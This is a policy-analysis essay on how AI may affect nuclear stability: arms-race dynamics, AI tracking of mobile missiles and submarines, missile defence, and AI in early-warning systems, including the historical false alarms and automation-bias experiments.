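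The paradox makes the effect of an arms race on nuclear risk hard to predict. The risk is the number of disputes, times the chance that a dispute becomes a war, times the chance that the war goes nuclear. Suppose two rivals without nuclear weapons have ten disputes in a decade, each with an 8% chance of war. If acquiring nuclear weapons doubles the number of disputes but cuts the chance of war in each to 2%, the expected number of wars halves, from 0.8 to 0.4. Yet each of those wars could now go nuclear, and there are twice as many disputes in which someone could make a mistake.

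Nuclear weapons may also weaken arms races, because a state that can retaliate with them has less need to match every conventional purchase. Smith notes that Indian and Pakistani spending roughly followed Richardson's equations from 1962 to 1997, then stopped doing so at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. This is only one pair of countries, and such estimates vary a good deal depending on how spending is measured.

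None of these studies can estimate the probability of nuclear use between nuclear-armed states, because there are no cases of it. The bombings of 1945 were against Japan, which had no nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear-armed states have had 100 independent disputes with one another. A record of no nuclear use would be consistent with zero risk, but it would also occur about one time in 20 if the risk were 3% per dispute.

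The effect of an arms race is even harder to detect. Suppose an arms race triples the risk of nuclear use from 0.1% to 0.3% per dispute. The chance of 100 disputes passing without nuclear use would then fall from 90% to 74%, so a record of no nuclear use would barely help distinguish the two risks. There are also few cases without an arms race to compare against, because the United States and the Soviet Union account for a large share of the history and were building up their forces for most of it.

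The causes differ as well. Wars in these data begin when governments decide to fight, while nuclear use could follow from a false warning or from an attack on command systems during a war already under way. An odds ratio of three or four for conventional war is very weak evidence about the risk of nuclear use by either route.

### Whether AI is harder to count

AI could make an arms race worse than an equally expensive build-up in ships or missiles would if, as Singer argues, a rival's strength in AI is harder to measure. Budgets are of limited help in judging that strength because, as Smith observes, spending measures inputs rather than the resulting capability, even for ordinary forces.

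In both models, poor information can lead states to arm more. If uncertainty makes each side assume the worst, each reacts more strongly to the other in Richardson's equations. In the example that settled at $50 billion, raising the strength of that reaction from 0.2 to 0.3 would double the final level to $100 billion, and anything above 0.4 would start a runaway race. In Fearon's model, states need more arms if a rival can build in secret. With m at 1.5, three units each are enough when a rival can secretly add one. If it could secretly add two, they would need five.

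Uncertainty might also make a race last longer. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* describes arms races as a costly way for states to reveal information they could not credibly share otherwise. When a state launches ten destroyers, its rival learns what it can build and how much it is willing to spend. The rival might learn nothing from ten upgrades to targeting software, so the race could continue without either side finding out much about the other.

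Governments have also been very bad at counting ships, bombers and missiles, which weakens this argument. In 1909 British ministers feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction of dreadnoughts. The Admiralty had asked for six new ships that year, but Britain ordered eight. The feared acceleration did not happen.

American fear of a "bomber gap" began in the mid-1950s. At an air show in 1955, Soviet bombers flew past, circled out of sight and flew past again, making the fleet look larger than it was. American intelligence forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers within a few years, and the United States expanded production of its own B-52s. The Soviet Union built far fewer than forecast. After it launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the fear shifted to missiles. Official American forecasts allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s,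 and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the United States was well ahead.

Estimates were therefore wrong by a factor of ten or more even for weapons that a person could in principle have counted. Secrecy and worst-case thinking were enough to cause these errors. A state could have made the same mistakes about any new weapon it could not see, so that part of the fear applies to arms races in general.

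Photography ended both gaps. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, and satellites followed in 1960. This worked because bombers and missiles can be seen from above, whereas software cannot. An observer today can photograph data centres, estimate how many processors they hold and test any commercial model that the armed forces might adapt. Wars and exercises also reveal something about the finished systems. But none of this shows how well a secret targeting program works, and an update could make last month's estimate worthless. The effect specific to AI is therefore likely to be that mistaken estimates last longer. The missile gap lasted about four years, and a comparable "AI gap" might have no obvious end.

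The imagined gaps did not lead directly to war. The United States overestimated the Soviet Union, and a state that believes it is behind usually arms instead of attacking, unless it expects its rival's lead to become permanent. But the false estimates contributed to an American missile build-up that continued after the gap had vanished. Historians often list the resulting Soviet inferiority among Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba, the move that set off the nuclear crisis of 1962.

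Underestimating a rival would be more dangerous in Fearon's model, where states attack because they think they can win. Software also makes this error easier, since outsiders may be unable to tell a mediocre program from a very good one kept secret.

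## AI-aided tracking of mobile missiles and submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines keep a country's nuclear weapons safe only while an attacker doesn't know where they are. AI can speed up the search for launchers considerably and helps a little with submarines. Most published work still finds that an attacker would be unlikely to destroy all of a large nuclear state's weapons at once, but small arsenals are much more vulnerable.

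### Why either side might strike first

Suppose a state would lose 100 cities if its rival attacked first, and 95 if it struck first itself, because most of the rival's weapons would survive to retaliate. If the state waits, its expected loss is 100 cities times the chance that the rival is about to attack, so striking first reduces its expected loss only if that chance is above 95%. If better tracking cut the loss from striking first to 40 cities, the threshold would fall to 40%.

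The rival may also fire first rather than lose its weapons. Short of that, it may send its launchers out of their bases early or adopt launch on warning. Either step could look like preparation for an attack and make the other side more afraid. Even partial surveillance can have this effect. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) point out in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that an attacker who can see forces preparing to leave their bases may think this is the last chance to hit them.

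A rival only has to believe the tracking works to feel this pressure. Geist and Lohn suggest that tracking that almost works could be more dangerous than tracking that already does. This may be because a state that expects to lose its deterrent soon has a motive to act while it still can.

The belief has some basis. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reported that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing investment in finding such missiles. The Pentagon has also funded research on software that searches satellite images for signs that North Korea is preparing a launch.

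### The steps of a disarming strike

An attacker has to complete six steps for nearly every enemy weapon, and at about the same time.

| Step | What AI can add | What else the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks faint signals out of noisy data | Sensors in range, their power supply, weather, how sound travels in water |
| Identify | Sorts launchers from other vehicles quickly | Sharp images and realistic examples to learn from |
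| Keep track | Predicts where a vehicle will reappear | Enough satellites, and drones with enough battery life |
| Pass on the location | Little | Communications that withstand jamming |
| Strike in time | Faster planning | Missile speed and the ability to change course in flight |
| Destroy | Very little | Number, accuracy and power of the warheads |

Detection depends mostly on hardware. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours in 2021. Persistent tracking therefore needs radar, which works at night and through cloud.

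Watching a whole country with radar satellites is expensive, and small satellites have not changed that. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area only 20% to 40% of the time, and raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites. Companies now build small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but each scans only about a hundredth of the area that a large one would. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about 100 small ones and cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion, which is not much less than the roughly $1 billion that each additional large satellite would have cost.

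AI helps most with identification, because satellites collect far more images than people can examine. But launchers are so rare that software that mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, by Fetter and Sankaran's estimate. That implies around a million other vehicles per launcher. An attacker who watches launchers leave known bases and follows them would have far fewer vehicles to sort through.

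AI can also fill gaps in coverage. According to a US Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet (AFRL, 2023), a set of programs called PreVAIL uses road maps and traffic data to predict where a vehicle will appear next and which way it will be facing. Such predictions could reduce the number of satellites an attacker needs, though a driver who knows about such software can take an unlikely route.

### How far a launcher can drive

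If a launcher drives at 40 km/h and a missile takes 30 minutes to reach it, the launcher can be anywhere within 20 km of where it started by the time the missile lands. That is a circle of about 1,257 square km. If a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, it covers about 28 square km, and the attacker needs at least 45 warheads to cover the circle. If the launcher has to stay on a single road, it can be anywhere along a 40 km stretch, which seven warheads can cover.

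Any delay between the last sighting of a mobile launcher and the launch of the attacking missile gives the driver more time to move, and the area where the launcher could be grows with the square of that time.

| Delay before firing | Possible area, square km | Warheads to cover it | Possible stretch of a single road, km | Warheads to cover it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 hours | 212,000 | 7,512 | 520 | 87 |
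| 1 hour | 11,310 | 400 | 120 | 20 |
| 5 minutes | 1,710 | 61 | 47 | 8 |
| None | 1,257 | 45 | 40 | 7 |

Software that cuts the delay from six hours to five minutes would reduce the area by more than 99%. After that, most of the remaining time is the missile's flight, so faster analysis barely helps. The figures for short delays are close to those of Fetter and Sankaran. They estimate that an attacker needs between several and a dozen warheads per launcher on a single road, and several dozen if the launcher can use other roads or drive off-road. Attacking 100 launchers would take 700 warheads at seven per launcher, and 4,500 at 45 per launcher. The higher figure is almost three times the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that New START allowed each side.

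Hypersonic gliders would make little difference to this. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a glider would take 19 minutes to fly 6,000 km and a ballistic missile on its usual path would take 25, but a ballistic missile on a lower path would be faster than both.

Live tracking could greatly reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs. If the attacking missile received the launcher's position until a minute before impact, the launcher could move less than 700 metres in the time left, and one warhead would be enough. But the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new information after launch, for fear that an enemy would interfere with it. A ballistic missile also releases its warheads about ten minutes into the flight, and they cannot steer after that. If updates continued until the release, the driver would still have 20 minutes to move, and the attacker would need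 20 warheads if the launcher could go off-road or five if it kept to a single road. To get the full benefit of AI tracking, a state would have to buy a new kind of long-range weapon.

### How many launchers would survive

Suppose an attacker targets 100 launchers and has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If the chance rises to 99%, one survives on average, and the attacker has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of destroying all 100. The attacker would need a 99.9% success rate per launcher to have a 90% chance of destroying them all.

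Those rates cover all six steps together. If each step worked 98% of the time, the whole sequence would work only 89% of the time. An overall rate of 99% requires each step to work about 99.8% of the time, including the ones that AI hardly affects.

The calculation also assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which is unrealistic. The launchers share a design, and their crews have the same training and camouflage. The attacker also uses the same software against all of them, so a net that hides one launcher from the software will probably hide many.

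In the extreme case, where all the errors are shared, the attack has a 99% chance of destroying all 100 launchers and a 1% chance of missing them all and facing retaliation from every one. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of a perfect strike is 99%, compared with 37% if errors are independent. With independent errors, the chance that even ten launchers survive is less than one in ten million. Shared errors could therefore make a disarming strike look more tempting, while adding a small risk of total failure that the attacker has no good way to measure.

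In a US Air Force test, engineers trained a program to recognise missiles seen from an oblique angle, then gave it images of several missiles from a sensor pointed almost straight down. The program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. Using several programs may not prevent such errors, because images designed to fool one neural network often fool others that different people trained separately.

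Much of this evidence is from 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved greatly since. Fetter and Sankaran also cite a 2020 forecast that computing costs would limit deep learning, which now looks wrong. But better software would still face an opponent that saves its best countermeasures for wartime. In the 1991 Gulf War, engineers had to change the software of the American Patriot missile defence system eleven times because Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused the system. An attacker would have no chance to make such corrections during a disarming nuclear strike.

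### Submarines

Radar and light barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly search for submarines by listening. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, said AI might help by combining data from different sensors. Software could combine sonar with magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull and satellite radar that might pick up a wake. Both doubt that this would be enough. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another, and shipping is making the oceans noisier.

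Physics limits each of these sensors. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, leaves no wake that a satellite could detect. Its magnetic field falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive has only ten times the range. Ordinary magnetic sensors work at a few hundred metres, and the best quantum sensors might reach 10 km.

Fetter and Sankaran calculate how many drones it would take to search for American missile submarines, which can patrol almost 300 million square km of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. A drone that could detect a submarine 5 km away and flew at 120 km/h would sweep a strip 10 km wide and cover 28,800 square km a day. Scanning the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in constant flight, roughly the number of commercial aircraft in the air at any moment. If AI doubled the detection range by finding fainter signals,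 the number would fall to 5,000, but a submarine at 5 knots could travel more than 200 km between scans.

Recent studies mostly agree that submarines will stay hard to find. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar offered a real but modest improvement. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) adds that the same technologies can help a navy protect its missile submarines from pursuers. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

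The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to "evaporate". Both could be right, because the study looked 30 years ahead while Sanchez was judging near-term threats.

Narrow waters are a more immediate problem than the open ocean. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy, with little or no help from AI, was often good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. Neither side struck first. That is only mildly reassuring, because the Soviet Union also had a large force of land-based missiles and did not depend on its submarines, whereas Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines.

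AI might also help indirectly, by designing better sensors and weapons. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. This argument is the most serious challenge to the reassuring studies, because it would apply to the steps that depend on hardware. But a state would still have to build and deploy the new equipment in large numbers, and rivals would probably notice it putting thousands of sensors into the sea.

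### How the hiding side can respond

Many countermeasures are cheap. Crews can hang netting over roads, move at night, or park in tunnels. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose vehicle looked like an ordinary lorry, and there were hundreds of thousands of those on Soviet roads. With nine convincing decoys for each launcher, an attacker would need ten times as many warheads.

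*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated attacks that used satellite radar to follow mobile launchers. Tracking the launchers took at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and low-cost countermeasures could defeat the system. MacDonald concluded that satellite radar was unlikely to upset strategic stability by threatening the survival of mobile missiles.

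A state can also attack the software or its inputs. It can jam the radar or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. To fool a classifier it has never seen, it can train a substitute program, find patterns that the substitute gets wrong, and paint them on its launchers. Generative AI could produce hundreds of false radio signals for every real one. Edward Geist, who wrote the 2018 RAND paper with Lohn, therefore thinks that AI may help deception more than detection and so preserve deterrence, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

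Countermeasures can also create dangers. A state that destroys satellites to hide its launchers may appear to be starting a war. Building more launchers is safer in a crisis. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying them all falls from 37% with 100 launchers to 5% with 300, of which about three would survive on average. But the rival may respond by building more warheads, and FPRI considers this kind of build-up a likely result of better tracking.

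### Reaching the same end without AI

Human analysts could do some of the same work. Simple software could first sort vehicles by size. If that left 300,000 large lorries, satellites photographed the country once an hour, and an analyst needed ten seconds to check each lorry, about 830 analysts would have to be on duty at any time. That means a staff of perhaps 4,000, which a superpower could afford. Checking 100 million vehicles would require 280,000 analysts on duty at once, and no state would hire that many. The AI-specific effect is therefore largest when an attacker wants to follow every launcher in a large country continuously, and smaller when it only needs occasional checks on a few known bases.

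Even without AI, better accuracy threatens missiles in fixed silos. The distance at which a blast can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of the warhead's explosive power, so a warhead that lands ten times closer can destroy the silo with a thousandth of the power. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attack on American silos would kill between one and seven million people with current warheads, but between 10,000 and 40,000 with warheads that small. They worry that the lower death toll would make an attack seem less unthinkable.

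In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russian forces at their normal peacetime alert. They gave it a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and long-range land missile. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) extended the argument to other countries. In his summary for a talk at King's College London, Lieber attributes the growing vulnerability of nuclear forces to more accurate weapons and a revolution in remote sensing. AI can make that sensing more useful, but the trend was under way before modern AI could contribute much.

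Missile defence could also weaken retaliation, because a system that could not stop a full attack might stop the warheads left after a first strike. Suppose the attacker has 20 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying a warhead. Against 100 warheads, they would stop about 16. If a first strike leaves the victim with only ten, the attacker can fire two interceptors at each. Each warhead then has a 4% chance of getting through, and there is a 66% chance that none does. Decoys would lower those odds, and a flaw shared by all the interceptors could reduce them drastically.

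Golden Dome, the planned American shield, could therefore worry Russia and China even if it is useless against a full attack. AI might help it tell warheads from decoys, but the AI would have to learn from missile tests that rivals can disguise. The main obstacle is still the number and cost of interceptors. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. That is $175 billion a year, nearly 19 times Golden Dome's 2027 funding in the Senate's draft budget.

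States have already responded to missile defence. Geist and Lohn attribute Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, now called Poseidon, to its fear of American missile defences and counterforce weapons. Russia and China are also developing nuclear-armed hypersonic gliders that fly too low for the main American interceptors to hit. Fetter and Sankaran think these gliders improve stability because they make retaliation more certain. Their argument counts against Singer's proposal to make hypersonic weapons the first target of arms control.

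In a 2022 joint statement, Russia and China objected to the United States combining missile defence with precise non-nuclear weapons for disarming strikes. AI would make that combination more threatening, but their objection was to interceptors and accuracy rather than AI.

### Large and small arsenals

The United States has no road-mobile nuclear missiles. It relies on submarines in the open ocean, bombers and 400 missile silos, so AI that finds mobile launchers does not threaten its ability to retaliate. Russia and China use mobile launchers and keep their missile submarines closer to home, where they are easier to protect. Better tracking on land would therefore affect those two countries more.

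China spent decades with a much weaker deterrent than it has now. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. China nevertheless treated its force as adequate, which suggests that a state may feel able to deter an attack without being certain that it could retaliate. These results also mean that China's vulnerability did not begin with AI. In an earlier brief, Wu (2015) warned that even a small American missile defence could neutralise an arsenal as small as China's.

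Cunningham and Fravel noted in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that threats to China's ability to retaliate could strongly pressure it to enlarge its nuclear force or adopt a posture such as launch on warning. China has since enlarged its force. Lieber and Press wrote in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023) that China was on track to go from about 350 to 700 deliverable warheads within a few years, and the Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035. Missile defence and American precision weapons are probably enough to explain much of this growth, though fear of AI tracking may have added to it.

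Countries with few launchers have far less room for error.

| Launchers | Chance that none survives if each attack succeeds 90% of the time | If each succeeds 99% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 5% |

With ten launchers, raising the chance of destroying each one from 90% to 99% turns a likely failure to destroy them all into a likely success. A small country such as North Korea also has fewer roads to watch, and a stronger enemy can station aircraft and missiles nearby to cut flight time. Even then, the attacker has to accept a one in ten chance of losing at least one city, and it cannot test that estimate.

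The greater danger may come from how a small nuclear state tries to protect itself. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects states that are confident they could retaliate after a first strike to take fewer risks with AI. A government with ten launchers has little reason for that confidence. It could keep them dispersed and ready to fire, or let local commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. Either step would make the weapons harder to destroy but would also raise the risk of firing one by mistake.

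## AI in early warning and launch systems

No nuclear state appears to let AI order a launch, but the United States is developing software to help officers judge whether a missile warning is real. Good software could make false alarms rarer, but it could also make officers less willing to question the ones that remain.

### From sensor to launch order

In the United States, warning of a missile attack usually starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, judge whether the signals show an attack. If they think so, commanders brief the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order goes out as a short coded message, and the crews of silos, submarines and bombers check the codes before they fire.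 Singer estimates in AI Frontiers that this process traditionally left 15 to 30 minutes to verify a strike and weigh a response.

Parts of the chain from warning to launch have run automatically since the 1960s, without machine learning. Once someone activates the American launch message, for example, machines carry it to the crews. AI is now entering mainly at the start of the chain, in early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American warning systems as semi-automated, with software tracking possible launches and people interpreting the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, has since announced plans for software to combine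 satellite, radar and other intelligence.

Other American projects are further from the launch decision. Scharre and Depp mention AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks. The Air Force wants a single AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*.

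Much less is public about other countries.

| Country | AI or automation in the nuclear chain | Who decides on a launch |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI in development or planned for filtering missile tracks, combining warning data, network security and maintenance | Law and policy call for a person |
| Russia | Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system, may still be active; Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, is in development | No pledge of human control |
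| China | No AI for nuclear decisions in the public procurement requests | Agreed with the United States in 2024 that people should |
| Britain and France | Little public detail | Both have pledged that people will |
| North Korea | Little public detail | A 2022 law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system |
| India, Pakistan and Israel | Little public detail | Political leaders, as far as outsiders know |

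The pledges cover the decision to launch, but AI is being introduced into the steps that inform that decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes this point and notes that AI already supports intelligence analysis and targeting in conventional wars.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose one warning period in 100,000 contains a real attack. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one period out of 1,000. Over 100,000 periods it will almost certainly catch the one attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms, so an alarm is right about 1% of the time. Bayes' rule, which combines the rarity of an event with the reliability of the evidence for it, gives the same answer:

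P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 1%

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten raises the share of alarms that are real to 9%, which is still ten false alarms for every real one. Adding a second detector of the original quality raises it far more, if the two detectors' errors are independent and officers act only when both raise an alarm.

| Warning system | False alarms per 100,000 periods | Chance that an alarm is real |
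|---|---:|---:|
| One detector | 100 | 1% |
| One detector with a tenth of the false alarms | 10 | 9% |
| Two original detectors that must agree, with independent errors | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two original detectors that must agree, but share a tenth of their false alarms | 10 | 9% |

This is why the United States looks for radar confirmation of what its satellites show. Software that merges the satellite and radar data before an officer sees them could weaken that check, because one flaw in the software might corrupt both. As the last row shows, if the two sensors shared even a tenth of their errors, most of the benefit of having a second sensor would be lost.

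The credibility of an alarm also depends on politics. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack in a given period from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the chance that an alarm from the single original detector is real rises from 1% to 50%. Officers would be right to take the alarm more seriously, so a false alarm is most dangerous when relations are already bad.

A 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that warning systems had produced 147 false alarms in 18 months, about two a week, that were serious enough for American officers to evaluate as possible attacks.

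### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

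On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors showed nothing. The warning network constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip worth less than a dollar had changed some of the zeros to twos. The false alarm happened again three days later.

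The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system called Oko appeared to show one American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed none, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

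Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. That may overstate the danger, since Petrov's superiors would also have had the radar data and only the top leadership could order a launch. But those leaders would still have received a report of an attack at a very tense moment, with only minutes to consider it.

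None of these failures involved machine learning. The causes were a mix-up between training and live data, a faulty chip, and a sensor that met conditions its designers had not allowed for. Any automated warning system could fail in these ways, so the failures are weak evidence for a danger specific to AI. AI might have caught the chip's error, because a program that detects unusual patterns could have flagged the nonsensical missile counts.

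In all three cases, people rejected the machine's output. This is encouraging, but they had reasons to be suspicious. The 1980 displays contradicted one another, and Petrov knew that Oko was new and unreliable. A future false alarm might come from software that has worked perfectly for ten years, which would give officers less reason to doubt it.

### Learning to recognise an attack

Machine-learning software needs examples to learn from, and there has never been a nuclear missile attack. Engineers could train it to recognise a rocket's heat, because they have plenty of data from missile tests and the hundreds of space rockets launched each year. For a large attack they would have to use simulations, which would contain only what the designers had thought of. A simulation written before 1983 would probably have left out the kind of sunlight reflection off clouds that caused a Soviet satellite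 system to report a false missile attack that year.

Simulated data can also make software badly overconfident. Suppose that half the training examples show attacks, so that the software has enough of them to learn from. In training, about 99.9% of alarms from the detector in the earlier example would be correct, and the software might assign the same confidence to an alarm in actual use. With one attack in 100,000 periods, the correct figure is still 1%. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common attacks are, but no one knows that rate.

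The one-in-1,000 error rate applies only if mistakes happen by chance. An enemy who understood the software could choose inputs that make it fail, and tests against random errors would reveal little about how often that would work. An attacker would want to hide a real launch, while a third party that wanted two rivals to fight might try to fake one. Someone who tampered with the training data could leave a weakness in place for years.

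Older warning computers can also be hacked. The risk specific to AI is that it can make errors that operators cannot trace. Engineers could find and replace the faulty chip that caused false missile warnings in 1980, but they may never discover which training examples led a neural network to mistake a reflection for a missile.

### How far people defer to machines

The danger grows if officers stop checking. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond to an event, and half had only their instruments. The researchers told the first group that the aid could be wrong but that the instruments were always right.

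The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aid also gave six false instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these (65%), and almost a quarter followed all six.

Yet the aided students did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without the aid. They gained more correct responses on routine events than they lost on the 12 where the aid failed. That result would favor using the aid in many jobs, but not in nuclear warning, where one mistake could outweigh any number of correct routine judgments.

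The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%, but they still followed its false instructions. This suggests that they were saving themselves the effort of checking, and that warning an officer that software is fallible may not be enough to make the officer vigilant. A follow-up by the same researchers found that pairs made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced obedience to false instructions but not the number of missed events.

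Professional pilots showed a similar pattern. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in one simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message, although researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to look for. The pilots said afterwards that such a message alone would not justify a shutdown.

In a much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person did five practice rounds and then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described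 its source as thoroughly tested.

People who knew the least about AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after getting advice from it. The chance was 25% among those who knew a little more and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

The experiment is weaker evidence of automation bias than its size suggests. Participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so many of the changed answers may have been sensible. The differences are also small compared with the 65% obedience that Skitka found, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

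Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. Across all the easier trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

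The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested sources. Military training may therefore help, although the cadets took the test three years after the public did and had volunteered for it.

Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, which they call algorithm aversion. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably far too high, because it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The number of trials counted roughly matches the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. Aversion can still be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian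 airliner, killing 290 people.

None of these experiments resembles work in a warning centre, where an officer may go an entire career without seeing a real attack. The stakes could make officers more careful, or years without an attack could make them less careful. An earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. More consistently accurate warning software could therefore make officers less likely to catch its errors.

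In the earlier example, the original detector raised a false alarm in one period out of 1,000. If the officer on duty accepts one in 100 of these alarms as real, a false warning reaches the leadership once in 100,000 periods. If new software cuts false alarms to one period in 10,000, but the officer comes to trust it and accepts one in ten, false warnings reach the leadership as often as before. If the officer accepts one in five, they reach the leadership twice as often.

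### Overtrust, distrust and calibration

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to change over time. Early on, enthusiasm leads people to trust a system more than its performance justifies. After accidents and disappointments, trust falls while the technology keeps improving, so people may reject a system that would help them. With experience, expectations come to match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

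Horowitz considers the period of overtrust the most dangerous for strategic stability, but distrust can also do harm. Union generals in the American Civil War were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked, and their army probably suffered for it. An officer who ignores good software might likewise miss evidence that a warning is false. Horowitz adds that a little excess distrust could be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias.

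People need feedback to learn how far to trust a machine, and officers who use warning systems may never get enough of it. They can find out how often the software raises false alarms, but only a real attack would show whether it can recognise one. The theory also sets no dates for its stages, which makes it hard to test.

The most testable prediction is that states unsure of their second-strike capability will take more risks with AI. Two cases fit this pattern, although neither depends on AI. Soviet leaders built Perimeter when they feared that an American strike could kill them before they could respond, and North Korea, which has a small arsenal, passed its automatic-strike law in 2022.

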